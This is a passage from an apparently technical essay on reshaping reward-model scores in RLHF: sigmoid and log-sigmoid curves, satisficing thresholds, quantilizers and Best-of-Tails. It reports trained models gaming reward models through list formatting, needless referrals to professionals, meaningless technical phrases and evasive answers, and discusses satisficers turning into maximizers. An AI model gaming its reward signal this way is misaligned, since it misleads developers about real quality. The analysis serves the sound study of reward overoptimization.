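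average quality of the winner = ∫₀¹ Q(q) · n·qⁿ⁻¹ dq

A strictly rising curve leaves every response at the same percentile, so it doesn't change which of n samples scores highest. Suppose quality equals the percentile, written as a fraction, up to the 90th and drops to 0.5 above it. The average quality of the top-scoring sample is then 0.46 with n = 1, 0.64 with n = 4 and 0.51 with n = 32. The developer can avoid the decline by choosing a smaller n, but not by applying such a curve to the scores.

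The curve has to be strictly increasing. A cap on the score creates ties among the top responses, which leaves the choice of winner to the tie-breaking rule. Rounding can also create ties by accident. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 for any score more than about 6.2 points above the reference.

Softer selection also makes the size of the scores matter. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of best-of-n that draws one of the n samples at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its score. With a constant of 1, samples that score 0, 2 and 6 points above the reference are selected with probabilities of 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%. Applying the log-sigmoid to the scores first changes these to 21%, 37% and 42%.

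Applying a curve to a two-valued reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, changes little. Any rising function of such a reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of it, so in KL-penalized training it has the same effect as a different β. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes even that effect when any KL term is separate from the reward, because it samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Video-ToC* (2026), a paper on video question answering, considers giving larger rewards for right answers to questions that need more reasoning, and notes that this division cancels the difference.

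### Where the curve matters

KL-penalized training multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp((u₁ − u₀)/β), so with more than two possible scores, the curve determines how strongly training favours one over the other. It also determines which prompts have the most influence on training. Under the raw score, raising a response from 4 to 5 points above the reference on one prompt counts as much as raising a response from −2 to −1 on another. Under the log-sigmoid, the second improvement counts about 70 times as much as the first.

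The same thing happens when a developer chooses between finished models by their average score. Suppose one model scores 3 points above the reference on every prompt, while another scores 8 points above it on half the prompts and equals it on the rest. The second model has the higher raw average, 4 against 3, but the first has the higher average log-sigmoid, −0.05 against −0.35.

Adding scores from several reward models raises a similar issue, even in best-of-n. Wang and colleagues compare a response that would beat the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness with one that would beat it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw scores add up to 4.4 for both responses, so they tie. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 81% for the first response and 45% for the second. If the two judgements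 are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, each product is the probability that the response is good on both counts.

The right curve also depends on how the model's outputs are selected after training. Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any selection method, KL-penalized training on some transformed reward gives the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. If users will see the best of four samples, a convex curve works better because selection will discard poor samples. If an attacker will keep the worst of several samples, a concave curve such as the logarithm of the reward's percentile works better than the percentile itself. Choosing the curve this way improved win rates after selection by up to 3 to 8%.

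### Bending each score before averaging

A bounded curve protects against extreme scores only if the developer applies it to each score before averaging. In the Student-t example, a policy raised its average score by 15 points by giving 0.001% of its responses scores above one million. A sigmoid of that average is already 0.9999997 out of a possible 1, so improving the other 99.999% of responses can add almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues conclude that under such an objective, all near-optimal policies have almost no gain in true quality. If the developer instead applies the sigmoid to each score, the extreme responses can add at most 0.00001 to the average.

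A concave curve doesn't always solve the heavy-tail problem, even when the developer applies it to each score. If the scores follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, taking the square root of large scores still leaves a heavy tail, so some policies combine an enormous average utility with almost no KL divergence. Taking the logarithm makes the tail light, since the chance that the logarithm of a score exceeds x falls like e^(−3x). A KL-penalized optimum then exists if β, the weight on the KL penalty, is above one third. The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid have an upper limit, so an optimum exists for every positive β.

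Applying a curve to average rewards is still useful when rewards take only two values and no score can be extreme. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that common algorithms already contain such a curve. Each algorithm in effect maximizes a rising function of p, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, averaged over questions. The table gives the slope of that function, which is the weight the algorithm puts on a small improvement in p. The curves for the last two methods are approximations for large numbers of samples.

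| Method | Function of p | Slope at p = 10% | Slope at p = 50% | Slope at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training only on the model's right answers | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

Training only on right answers gives less weight to further gains on questions the model already answers well. GRPO does this only until the model's probability of answering correctly, p, reaches 50%. Above that, its curve gets steeper again. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either function to p itself. With one question, or with a model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly, all three have the same optimum.

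### Training on the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on PaLM 2-XXS, a small instruction-tuned language model from Google. They used comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on half of each set and used the other half for reinforcement learning. They ran reinforcement learning with many KL penalties to compare the two utilities at similar KL divergences.

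The evaluation used two automatic judges. One was a much larger reward model, trained on the same preference data. It counted a response as a win if the response scored above the 85th percentile of the base policy's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a larger PaLM 2 model, which chose between a response from the trained model and one from the base policy. According to both judges, training on the log-sigmoid did better than training on the raw score at every level of KL divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

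At similar KL divergences, the log-sigmoid also produced a narrower range of scores, with fewer very low or very high ones. The lack of very high scores follows from the curve, which gives almost no extra credit for them, so it isn't separate evidence of better responses. Changes in the text are better evidence. Models trained on the raw score learned to format answers as lists and to tell users to see a doctor, lawyer or other professional, both of which the reward models favoured. Training with the log-sigmoid greatly reduced both habits.

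Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, so the gain doesn't come from the noise reduction that subtracting a baseline can bring in reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues then trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, counting a response as a win if it beat the base policy's median on both. Adding the log-sigmoids of the two scores worked better than the best weighted sum of the raw scores, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n with up to 191 samples. Best-of-n and lightly trained models showed little overoptimization, so Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gain there to favouring responses that do well on both goals. The gap was much larger at high KL divergence, which they attribute to less overoptimization.

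### A steeper penalty for low scores

A second team at Google used the economics of diminishing returns to arrive at similar curves. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2B on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, transforming only the harmlessness score. Their preferred curve doubles scores below zero and replaces a score r above zero with log(r + 1).

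A larger Gemma model compared each model trained with the curve to one trained on the plain sum. The table shows how often it chose the former, counting a tie as half a win.

| Harmlessness curve below zero | Harmlessness curve above zero | Preferred on harmlessness | Preferred on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of 2 | Logarithm | 61% | 52% |
| Slope of 2 | Straight line with a slope of 1 | 57% | 59% |
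| Slope of 1 | Logarithm | 57% | 27% |

All three curves are concave, since even the second bends at zero. But the flattening above zero hardly mattered. Replacing the logarithm with a straight line lowered the harmlessness result by four points and raised the helpfulness result by seven.

The third curve is the closest in shape to the log-sigmoid, and it did badly on helpfulness because the model kept evading questions. The curve's shape doesn't easily explain the evasion. Evading earns extra harmlessness points, so flattening the harmlessness score above zero should reduce the incentive to evade. Chance differences between training runs may account for part of the result.

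### Training on the sigmoid

Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared more alternatives in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which proposes the plain sigmoid. They trained Gemma2-2B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict future rewards. They made one pass over about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly.

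The table gives results on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The AlpacaEval column shows the win rate, adjusted for response length, against the model before reinforcement learning. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
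| Score standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one model trained this way wrote a string of meaningless technical-sounding phrases. The sigmoid prevented this, but so did rescaling the score by its minimum and maximum, which is linear at any given moment. Most of the sigmoid's advantage over the raw score therefore didn't require a concave curve. The curve helped more in longer training. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate fell with the rescaled score but held up with the sigmoid.

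Clipping failed even though it limits high scores. Its upper limit follows the running mean, so it rises with the model's scores. The sigmoid's limit stays fixed because its reference responses don't change during training. When Fu and colleagues tried fixed ceilings on the raw score, lower ceilings did reduce overoptimization.

Fu and colleagues' weak result with the log-sigmoid seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' findings. The win rate still fell as the proxy score rose, and the trained model's responses were 73% longer than the original model's. The KL penalty may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues used coefficients of about 0.02 to 0.14 with the log-sigmoid for helpfulness, while Fu and colleagues used 0.005, although the two studies also used different reward models and training code. Another possible reason is that the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so very bad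 responses can still produce large negative rewards and disrupt training.

Fu and colleagues next compared the sigmoid with the raw score on the helpfulness data from Bai and colleagues, using four language models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, three of the four models deteriorated when trained on the raw score, and Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. All three remained stable with the sigmoid. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved gradually with either reward.

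The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% when trained on the raw score, and ended at about 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with the raw score (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%). Llama did better than with either reward when trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model and reached about 74%.

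Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons by hand and preferred the sigmoid-trained model 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. They didn't judge any models trained on the raw score, so their results support the automatic judge but don't directly test the sigmoid's advantage. Fu and colleagues also report that the sigmoid had only a limited effect on the peak win rate during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, which matters less to a developer who can tell when to stop training.

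### A case where the sigmoid slowed learning

*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on video generation, uses the raw reward score, clipped to a fixed range, because a sigmoid flattened the reward too much. Its reward model learns to distinguish real videos from generated ones. Once the model becomes confident, the sigmoid gives nearly the same reward to every generated video, and training stalls.

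This is evidence against the sigmoid more than against discounting high scores. A video that the reward model confidently recognises as generated has a very low score. The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so it barely rewards improving such a video. The log-sigmoid is almost straight at the low end, so it would still have rewarded improvement.

### What could explain the gains

These experiments don't show why a concave curve helps. It might correct for errors at high scores, as the calibration argument suggests. But it also limits the size of the rewards, which can make training more stable, and it can keep the model closer to the base policy.

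Fu and colleagues' models may have done better largely because they moved less from the base policy. Every reward was used with the same KL coefficient, and the sigmoid's slope is never more than one quarter, so the KL penalty was at least four times as large relative to a point of raw score as it was in training on the raw score itself. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw score also improved the win rate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds a theoretical reason. If a reward varies little among the initial model's responses, both the proxy score and true quality rise slowly. After a fixed number of steps, a model trained on a flattened reward may therefore look better only because it has not yet started to overoptimize.

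Wang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing models at similar KL divergences, which required smaller KL coefficients with the log-sigmoid than with the raw score. But they judged the models by win rate, which counts a narrow win the same as a large one. The log-sigmoid similarly gives little extra reward for a larger margin once a response is well ahead. The raw score could have produced higher average quality and still lost by this measure, so the result doesn't establish that the log-sigmoid raises average quality.

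Fu and colleagues favour the explanation that the sigmoid stabilises training. Their critic's prediction errors were smaller and steadier with the sigmoid, and the benefit shrank with GRPO, which has no critic to destabilise. They also prove that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, that limit is one million, which is too loose to explain the improvement they saw.

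Another possible explanation for the GRPO results is that GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can undo the sigmoid's flattening. Suppose three responses score 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. Their sigmoids differ by only about 0.002, but after GRPO's normalization the rewards are −1.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The raw scores would give −1.2, 0 and 1.2. So even this far above the reference, the sigmoid barely weakens the push toward higher scores.

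None of these experiments trained a model on a measured calibration curve. If concave curves help because they correct for errors in the reward model's scores, a measured curve should do better than a standard sigmoid. In Fu and colleagues' data, scores began to track quality less closely about 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. A cleaner test would compare a measured curve with a straight line at the same KL divergence and the same spread of rewards, and would use human ratings of response quality instead of win counts.

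## Satisficing and thresholds for "good enough"

The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid flatten gradually, so every extra point above the reference response still earns a little credit. A developer could instead decide which score is good enough and give no credit beyond it. The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for looking for an option that meets a standard instead of the best option.

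### Simon's reason for stopping early

Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people know all their options, can rank every outcome, and can calculate which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that anyone does this in complicated situations. In his simpler model, an outcome has a payoff of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. Someone selling a house might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Psychologists call such a boundary an aspiration level. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described this paper and a 1956 sequel as first steps toward a theory of how people choose when they can't know or calculate everything. In this theory, people search until they find an option that reaches their aspiration level, and then stop.

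Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of searching needed. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one. Sixteen moves allow about 10²⁴ variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

Simon expected the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. He replied that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that a step from 0 to 1 can approximate a utility function that rises steeply at first and then hardly at all, which is the argument that extra quality is worth less. Neither reply concerns measurement error, since the seller knows exactly how much money each offer would bring.

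Search costs and measurement errors can move the threshold in opposite directions. Simon showed that a seller who knows the distribution of future offers should accept any offer that beats what they can expect by waiting. Suppose a developer samples responses one at a time, the scores are perfectly accurate and follow a standard normal distribution, and each sample costs as much as 0.1 points of quality is worth. The developer should then stop at the first response that scores at least 0.9, which takes about five samples on average. If sampling becomes ten times cheaper, the threshold rises to 1.94 and the average search to about 38 samples. Errors in the score give no such reason to raise the threshold, and cheaper sampling makes it easier to reach the scores where large errors are common. A threshold on a reward model's score therefore needs a justification besides search costs, either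 from the calibration curve or from the declining value of extra quality.

Simon also suggested that people's aspiration levels rise when they easily find satisfactory options and fall when they don't. A threshold that moves this way can be dangerous when the reward model has errors. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a ceiling that rose with the language model's own scores did not prevent collapse, while low fixed ceilings reduced overoptimization.

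### A cap and a step

A developer can turn the idea of "good enough" into a utility in two simple ways:

capped score: u(s) = min(s, c)

step: u(s) = 1 if s ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

The cap gives full credit for each point below the threshold c and none for points above it. The step gives credit only for crossing c. The cap is concave, but the step isn't, because it jumps at c.

Suppose the base policy produces four responses equally often, with scores of 0, 2, 4 and 12. The table shows how often the KL-penalized optimal policy produces each one when β = 1 and c = 4.

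| Utility | Score of 0 | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 99.96% |
| Capped score | 0.9% | 6.3% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Step | 13.4% | 13.4% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

If the score of 12 comes from a flaw in the reward model, either utility limits the damage, but the flawed response remains as common as the honest one with a score of 4.

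The effect of the step is easy to calculate. It multiplies the probability of every acceptable response by exp(1/β) and leaves the others alone, before the division by Z. If a is the share of the base policy's responses that are acceptable, the share after training is

a · exp(1/β) / (1 − a + a · exp(1/β))

If 20% of responses are acceptable at the start and β = 0.5, the acceptable ones are weighted by exp(1/β), or about 7.4. Their total weight is 0.2 × 7.4 = 1.48, against 0.8 for the rest, so their share rises to about 65%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.98%.

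As β approaches zero, the model stops producing unacceptable responses and samples acceptable ones in the same proportions as the base policy. The capped score leads to the same limit, since every response at or above c has the same maximum utility. The KL divergence in this limit is log(1/a), or 1.6 when 20% of responses are acceptable. Weakening the penalty can't push the optimum beyond this divergence, whereas with the raw score the optimum would keep moving toward the single highest-scoring response.

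This optimum may be hard to reach in training with a step-function reward. Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses are acceptable and GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt. In 92% of such groups no response passes, so all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. A capped score would still give more reward to a response that came close.

### How high to set the threshold

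If the threshold is too low, training stops improving responses that could still get better. Setting it too high can also waste the optimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error is heavy-tailed, keeping everything above a threshold returns average quality to the base level as the threshold rises. They suggest that this kind of selection could model a satisficing agent that picks acceptable actions at random, so the result may apply to satisficers too.

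In the earlier maths problem, half of the base policy's answers are right and the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. In the limit of small β, a threshold of 0 gives a model 62% accuracy. The best threshold is about 1.7, which 18% of answers pass, and it gives 74% accuracy. Accuracy falls back to 62% at a threshold of 6 and to 54% at a threshold of 20. With standard normal errors, a threshold of 6 would give 99.7%.

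A developer with graded responses can look for the best threshold directly. Raising the threshold c improves average quality as long as responses at the threshold are worse, on average, than those above it. In the Student-t example, the two averages become equal at 1.7. Raising c further removes responses that are better, on average, than the ones it keeps.

With a fixed β, a step score with a very high threshold fails in a different way, by barely changing the model. About one base-policy answer in 6,800 passes a threshold of 20, and training with β = 0.5 raises that share to only about one in 920. The trained model therefore behaves almost exactly like the base policy, whether or not the answers that pass are any good. A capped score with a very high threshold has the opposite problem, because it is almost the same as the raw score.

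### Quantilizers

A developer can also set the threshold by rank. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each by its original probability. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

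A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. The expected value of any non-negative measure of harm therefore grows by at most a factor of 1/q, even if nobody has thought of that harm. Suppose one in 10,000 of a language model's responses contains dangerous advice, and the reward model scores those responses 12 points above all the others, which have equal scores. A model trained on the raw score with β = 1 would give dangerous advice 94% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give it 1% of the time.

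Taylor proved that quantilization achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy with this guarantee. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely, the best strategy is to raise the highest-ranked actions to that limit, starting from the top, until the probabilities add up to 1. Best-of-10 also makes no response more than ten times as likely, but the response it picks is on average at the 91st percentile, compared with the 95th for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

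For a single prompt, a step utility with its threshold c at the 90th percentile of the base policy's scores gives the same policy as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 when β is close to zero. A larger β makes the policy favor acceptable responses less strongly. In the example where 20% of responses are acceptable and β = 0.5, acceptable responses become 3.2 times as likely as under the base policy, so expected harm can grow by at most that factor. With a quantilizer at q = 0.2, it could grow by a factor of up to five.

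The two approaches differ when prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose 1% of the answers to a hard problem are acceptable and the score identifies them perfectly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives an unacceptable answer 90% of the time. A step with a small enough β gives an acceptable one nearly every time, but it may multiply a hidden harm by up to 100. On an easy problem where 90% of answers are acceptable, the step changes little, while the quantilizer still selects the top tenth even though there is little left to gain. The step fits the argument that quality beyond some standard is worth little, whereas the quantilizer fits the worry that the reward model is wrong in unknown ways and doesn't require deciding what counts as acceptable.

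### What the guarantee covers

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so if ordinary responses already do a lot of harm, ten times as much may be intolerable. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed when the guarantee applies to true performance. If a proxy never understates any action's performance and overstates the base distribution's performance by k on average, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its proxy performance minus k/q. This guarantee fails if the proxy can understate performance by any amount. For example, 1% of responses might each do 1,000 units of harm, and another 1% might each do 1,000 units of good, none of which the proxy measures. The errors cancel, so k is zero, but the top 1% by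 proxy score could consist entirely of harmful responses.

Reward models err in both directions, so a developer would have to count only the overestimates. Sampling from the top fraction q of responses by score can raise the average overestimate by at most a factor of 1/q, but the resulting guarantee is often weak. Suppose score is quality plus error, and the two are independent standard normals. The top tenth of responses then average 2.5 in score and about 1.2 in quality. Overestimates average 0.4 across all responses, so the bound allows them to average 4 in the top tenth. It therefore guarantees only that average quality is at least −1.5, which is worse than the 0 a developer would get by picking at random from all responses. The bound is this low because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors, and independent normal errors do much less harm.

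Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In another, the goal was to score at pinball without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the proxy counted only points. In the third, a car between two hills was supposed to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. Reinforcement learning on the proxy gave high proxy scores and poor true performance in all three. The quantilizers, which learned to imitate the human demonstrations that the proxy ranked highest, did better.

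Quantilizers compared much less favourably with plain imitation of all the demonstrations. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. Pinball was the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers, so they could fall short of the guarantee.

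Repeated choices weaken the protection further. If a model picks each of ten replies in a conversation from the top half, any sequence of replies can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. A harm that depends on the whole conversation can grow by the same factor, even though each reply on its own is at most twice as likely.

For a single reply, a developer can approximate a quantilizer by sampling 100 responses and returning one of the ten highest-scoring at random. Training a model to behave this way is harder. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a participant who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI systems called training quantilizers an open problem. The proposal instead relies on diminishing marginal utility, which, unlike quantilization, is compatible with maximizing expected utility.

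### Whether a satisficer still maximizes

That compatibility is also the basis of an objection to satisficing. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) points out that an agent with a bounded utility function is still a maximizer. Suppose an agent wants nine paperclips and no more. After making them, it can still raise its expected utility by repeatedly counting them to become more certain that there are nine.

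Armstrong therefore prefers to define a satisficer as an agent that is content once its *expected* utility reaches a target. But such an agent may be able to reach the target easily by turning itself into a maximizer. In a reader's example that Armstrong added to the post, Sally is on a game show and wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss she gets eight, and if she wins she is offered nine and then, if she refuses, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. To meet her target, she has to become a maximizer, so that she would refuse the nine, take the ten, and expect 9 before the toss.

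Another reader replied that an agent whose utility stops rising at nine would value nine paperclips and ten equally, and so would have no reason to change. The two definitions also lead to different choices about long shots. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so it would satisfy an agent that caps the expected number at nine. An agent that caps the number in each outcome before averaging would find the gamble nearly worthless. Bending a policy's average score differs from bending each response's score in the same way, which favours bending each response's score. Armstrong accepts that an agent with a cap on each outcome wouldn't need to become a maximizer, but only because he considers it one already.

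The argument about self-transformation applies to agents that can redesign themselves or build other agents. An algorithm that only samples text, scores it and adjusts a model can do neither, though a language model trained to act as an agent might be able to. The point about bounded utility applies more directly to training. With a step utility, training keeps raising the share of responses that pass. But a given text has a fixed score, so once a response passes, making its success more certain gains nothing.

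The incentive to seek higher scores returns if the standard applies to true quality, which the score only estimates. Suppose a developer cares only whether quality is at least 1, and that quality and error are again independent and standard normal. A response that scores 2 has a 50% chance of meeting the standard. The chance is 92% at a score of 4 and 99.8% at 6. Although the standard is a sharp cutoff in quality, the chance of meeting it rises smoothly with the score, so the developer should still prefer a response that scores 4 to one that scores 2. With heavy-tailed errors, the chance would eventually fall back toward 16%, the share of the base policy's responses that meet the standard. Pushing the score ever higher would then be a mistake even for a developer who only wants to maximize the chance of meeting the standard.

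MIRI offers quantilizers as a way around the objection. Becoming a maximizer may be a good way to reach a target, but it isn't necessarily a good way to choose at random from the top tenth of ordinary actions. If people almost never respond to a task by building a maximizer, a quantilizer based on human actions will almost never do so either, because choosing from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely.

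One of Armstrong's readers also objected that "satisfactory" doesn't determine which of several satisfactory options an agent should choose. Some of them could be terrible by standards the target leaves out. KL-penalized training fills this gap, because the optimal policy chooses among equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as the base policy. Its behaviour above the threshold is therefore only as safe as the base policy's own responses above the threshold.

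### Thresholds on some goals but not others

People often have several goals that can't be measured in a common unit. Simon gives the example of comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. He proposes setting a separate threshold for each goal and accepting any option that meets them all.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that maximizes a primary score and sets minimum thresholds only for secondary scores. For example, it can maximize helpfulness while requiring a harmlessness score of at least 0. It works while the language model is generating a response, so the model needs no retraining.

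| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 9 | −2 | 7 |

If we add the scores, B and C tie for first. The threshold rule rejects C as too harmful and then chooses A, because B's extra harmlessness doesn't count.

Chehade and colleagues tested SITAlign on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and safety, with helpfulness as the primary goal. SITAlign met the harmlessness threshold and beat the best existing method for combining several goals during generation by 22.3% in helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 judged a response to win or tie. The comparison favors a method that stops pursuing harmlessness at the threshold, because the margin measures only helpfulness. A user who values additional harmlessness might prefer the other method's responses.

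SITAlign also leaves the primary score unbounded. If the helpfulness model overrates padded or flattering answers, the harmlessness threshold won't remove them, and SITAlign will still favour the answers with the highest helpfulness scores.

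## When high scores should keep their full weight

Discounting high scores has a downside when they reflect real gains that are worth having. In some situations the developer should leave the score unchanged, and in others the score needs a correction other than a concave curve.

### Scores that need no further correction

If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the calibration curve is a straight line, so expected quality is no reason to count gains at the high end for less. High scores also need no further discount if training has already corrected them. In an earlier example, responses with scores of 1, 2 and 3 had average qualities of 1, 1.6 and 1.8. A reward model trained directly on graders' marks might output 1, 1.6 and 1.8 itself. If the developer corrects those outputs again with the measured curve, joining its points with straight lines, they become 1, 1.36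 and 1.48. With β = 1, training then multiplies the odds of the best response over the second-best by 1.13, instead of the 1.22 that matches the measured qualities.

A developer can also discount for diminishing value twice. The amounts that Whitfill and Slocum's annotators said they would pay already reflect how little some improvements are worth to them, so the scores of a reward model trained on those amounts don't need a further discount.

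A measured calibration curve shows whether scores still need to be corrected for error. Even if the curve is straight, the developer may want to discount high scores because they care little about extra quality or dislike risk.

### Rare responses with accurate scores

Suppose 90% of the base policy's responses score 0, 9.9% score 2 and 0.1% score 8, and every score equals true quality. With β = 1, training on the raw score raises the share of responses that score 8 to 65%, and average quality is 5.5. Training on the log-sigmoid with a reference score of 2 raises that share to only 0.6%, and average quality is 0.7.

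Most of that gap comes from the KL penalty, which is stronger relative to the flattened utilities. If the developer lowers β to about 0.15, so that both policies have the same KL divergence, the log-sigmoid policy produces the excellent response 51% of the time and average quality reaches 5.1. The needless discount then lowers average quality by about 8%.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on how common high scores are, which varies by prompt. Their method samples N responses, scales the scores to run from 0 to 1, and picks one response at random with probability proportional to

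w(r) = [1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

Here λ controls how strongly the method favours high scores, and α lies between 1 and 2. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r/λ), as in KL-penalized training on the raw score. At α = 2, the weight is 1 + r/λ, which grows only linearly with r.

These weights amount to a concave curve. The KL-penalized optimum with β = 1 multiplies each response's probability by exp(u(r)), and exp(u(r)) equals w(r) when

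u(r) = log(1 + (α − 1) · r/λ) / (α − 1)

The slope of u is 1 / (λ + (α − 1)r), which falls as the score rises whenever α is above 1. With λ = 0.1 and α = 2, it falls from 10 at a score of 0 to 0.9 at a score of 1. With the same λ and α close to 1, it stays near 10 at every score. Choosing α for each prompt therefore determines how much to discount that prompt's high scores.

To choose it, Hsu and colleagues assume that the share of responses scoring within g of the maximum is g^(1/κ), and estimate κ from the K highest scores with a version of the Hill estimate:

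κ̂ = average over the top K scores of log( (1 − next score below the top K) / (1 − score) )

If the three highest scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and K is 2, the estimate is the average of log 4 and log 2, about 1.04. The method then sets α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. A prompt with the median estimate gets α = 1.5.

Hsu and colleagues use scores that have a maximum, and they call a large κ a "heavy tail" because many responses then score close to that maximum. This is different from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier. With κ = 10, 79% of responses score above 0.9, compared with 10% with κ = 1 and one in ten billion with κ = 0.1. Hsu and colleagues advise being cautious when high scores are common and trusting the score when they are rare.

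### Does rarity justify trust?

The theory behind this advice bounds how far the selected response's true quality can fall short of the best achievable. The bound improves when a rule raises the average score and worsens when the rule reweights the base policy's responses very unevenly. The penalty for uneven weights is ε · √(1 + χ²), where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses and χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures the unevenness. This penalty assumes the worst case, in which the errors fall on exactly the responses that the rule upweights.

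The rarity of high scores might matter because, when they are rare, best-of-n raises the average score much more for the same worst-case penalty. With n = 1,000, the factor √(1 + χ²) is about 22 whatever κ is, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. But the average score rises by 0.43 when κ = 0.1 and by only 0.09 when κ = 10, where most responses are already near the maximum.

The formal comparison of exponential and straight-line weights is less convincing, because its approximations become inaccurate under strong selection. With λ = 0.01, the approximate penalty factor for exponential weights is 251 when κ = 10 and 51 when κ = 0.1. The exact factors, with unlimited samples, are about 1.2 and 164,000. When high scores are rare, exponential weights move much further from the base policy and are far riskier by this measure. The theory therefore doesn't establish that rare high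 scores deserve more trust.

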